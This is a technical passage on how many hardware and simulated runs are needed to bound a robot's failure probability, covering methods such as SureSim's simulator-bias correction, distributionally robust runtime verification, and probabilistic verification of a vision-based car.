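Akella and Ames tested a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, in this way, requiring it to stay at least 0.35 m from four stationary obstacles. They recorded 50 runs of 15 seconds each and found no violation. They again counted steps rather than runs, 7,500 in total, and stated a limit of 0.19% on the probability of a violation. Fifty independent runs support a limit of 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is still useful for 12.5 minutes of testing.

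A limit of 1% would require 299 runs, or about 75 minutes of motion at 15 seconds per run, plus the time to reposition the robot and the obstacles. A limit of one in 10,000 would require 29,956 runs, or about five days of continuous motion. The robot would also wear during a test that long, so the last runs might not follow the same distribution as the first. A failure on hardware can damage the robot or hurt someone, which is another reason to begin in simulation.

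A guarantee based on hardware tests still depends on the other assumptions. The tests reflect one laboratory's floor and lighting and the starting positions chosen there, so the guarantee covers a new building only if conditions there follow the same distribution.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Recent methods try to save hardware runs by using real results to correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present one called SureSim, which bounds a robot's average performance. They draw a large set of real situations at random, such as objects and their positions, and recreate all of them in a simulator. They then also run a small random subset on the real robot. The estimate is

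average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 80% of all simulated runs. In the situations tested both in simulation and on the real robot, it succeeds in 75% of simulated runs and 60% of real ones. The simulator overstates success by 15 percentage points in these situations, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 15 = 65%. This estimate is right on average however wrong the simulator is, because the paired runs measure the simulator's bias.

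Simulation helps if it predicts the outcomes of individual real runs. If real and simulated results agree in 90% of situations, the difference between them has a variance of at most 0.10, while real results with a 60% success rate have a variance of 0.24, so the average difference takes fewer real runs to estimate than the success rate. If the simulator predicts poorly, the differences vary at least as much as the real results, and the method has no advantage. Badithela and colleagues show such a case and, as a precaution, offer a version that allocates a quarter of the permitted error probability to an interval from the real runs alone.

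In their experiments, the method needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware runs to reach similarly tight bounds. They evaluated a controller trained for a single task and π0, a general-purpose robot model that they fine-tuned on several tasks. *Beyond Binary Success* uses the same kind of correction in MetaFine, its evaluation framework for fine manipulation. MetaFine builds its simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs.

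For pass-or-fail scores, the average is the success rate, so these methods can also bound a failure probability. But they save few real runs when failures are rare, because only real runs can bound how often the simulator misses a failure. Showing at 95% confidence that missed failures occur in at most 5% of runs takes at least 59 real runs. If the robot passes all 59, those runs are enough to show, without the simulator, that its total failure rate is at most 5% at the same confidence.

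### Allowing for shift during use

Some methods predict during a run whether the machine is about to break its specification. They compare earlier predictions with what happened and subtract a margin for the prediction error. If conditions have changed since then, the margin may be too small. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) enlarges the margin, assuming the new distribution lies within a stated distance of the old one. In an experiment where predictions had to be valid for 80% of runs, only the version with the enlarged margin reached that target.

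*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies the idea to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. If the worst score within the margin is negative, a safety override takes control.

Both papers measure the distance between distributions with an f-divergence. One example is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the total variation between simulated and real trajectories is at most α, their failure rates also differ by at most α. The engineer can then test at ε−α as before, but α is still difficult to find.

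Data from the new surroundings can at least show whether an old model still fits. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) study a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill and estimates its position from camera images. They divide the car's positions and speeds into small cells, record how often each size of estimation error occurs in each cell, and put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each frequency. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities for probabilistic models, then finds the lowest probability of success that any frequencies within the intervals would give.

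When the surroundings change, applying Bayes's rule to newly collected runs gives the probability that the new error frequencies still lie within the old intervals. This nested guarantee gives both the probability that the model still holds and the chance of a safe run if it does. Wider intervals make the model more likely to hold in new surroundings but lower the success probability it can guarantee.

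The guarantee requires the model to hold in every cell that matters. Peper and colleagues summarise the cells by their median confidence, because cells with little data would otherwise dominate. The median is useful for detecting a change, but it can be high even if the model is wrong in almost half the cells. The car's states fill 1,073 cells. If each independently had a 99.9% chance of fitting the model, there would be only a 34% chance that all would fit.
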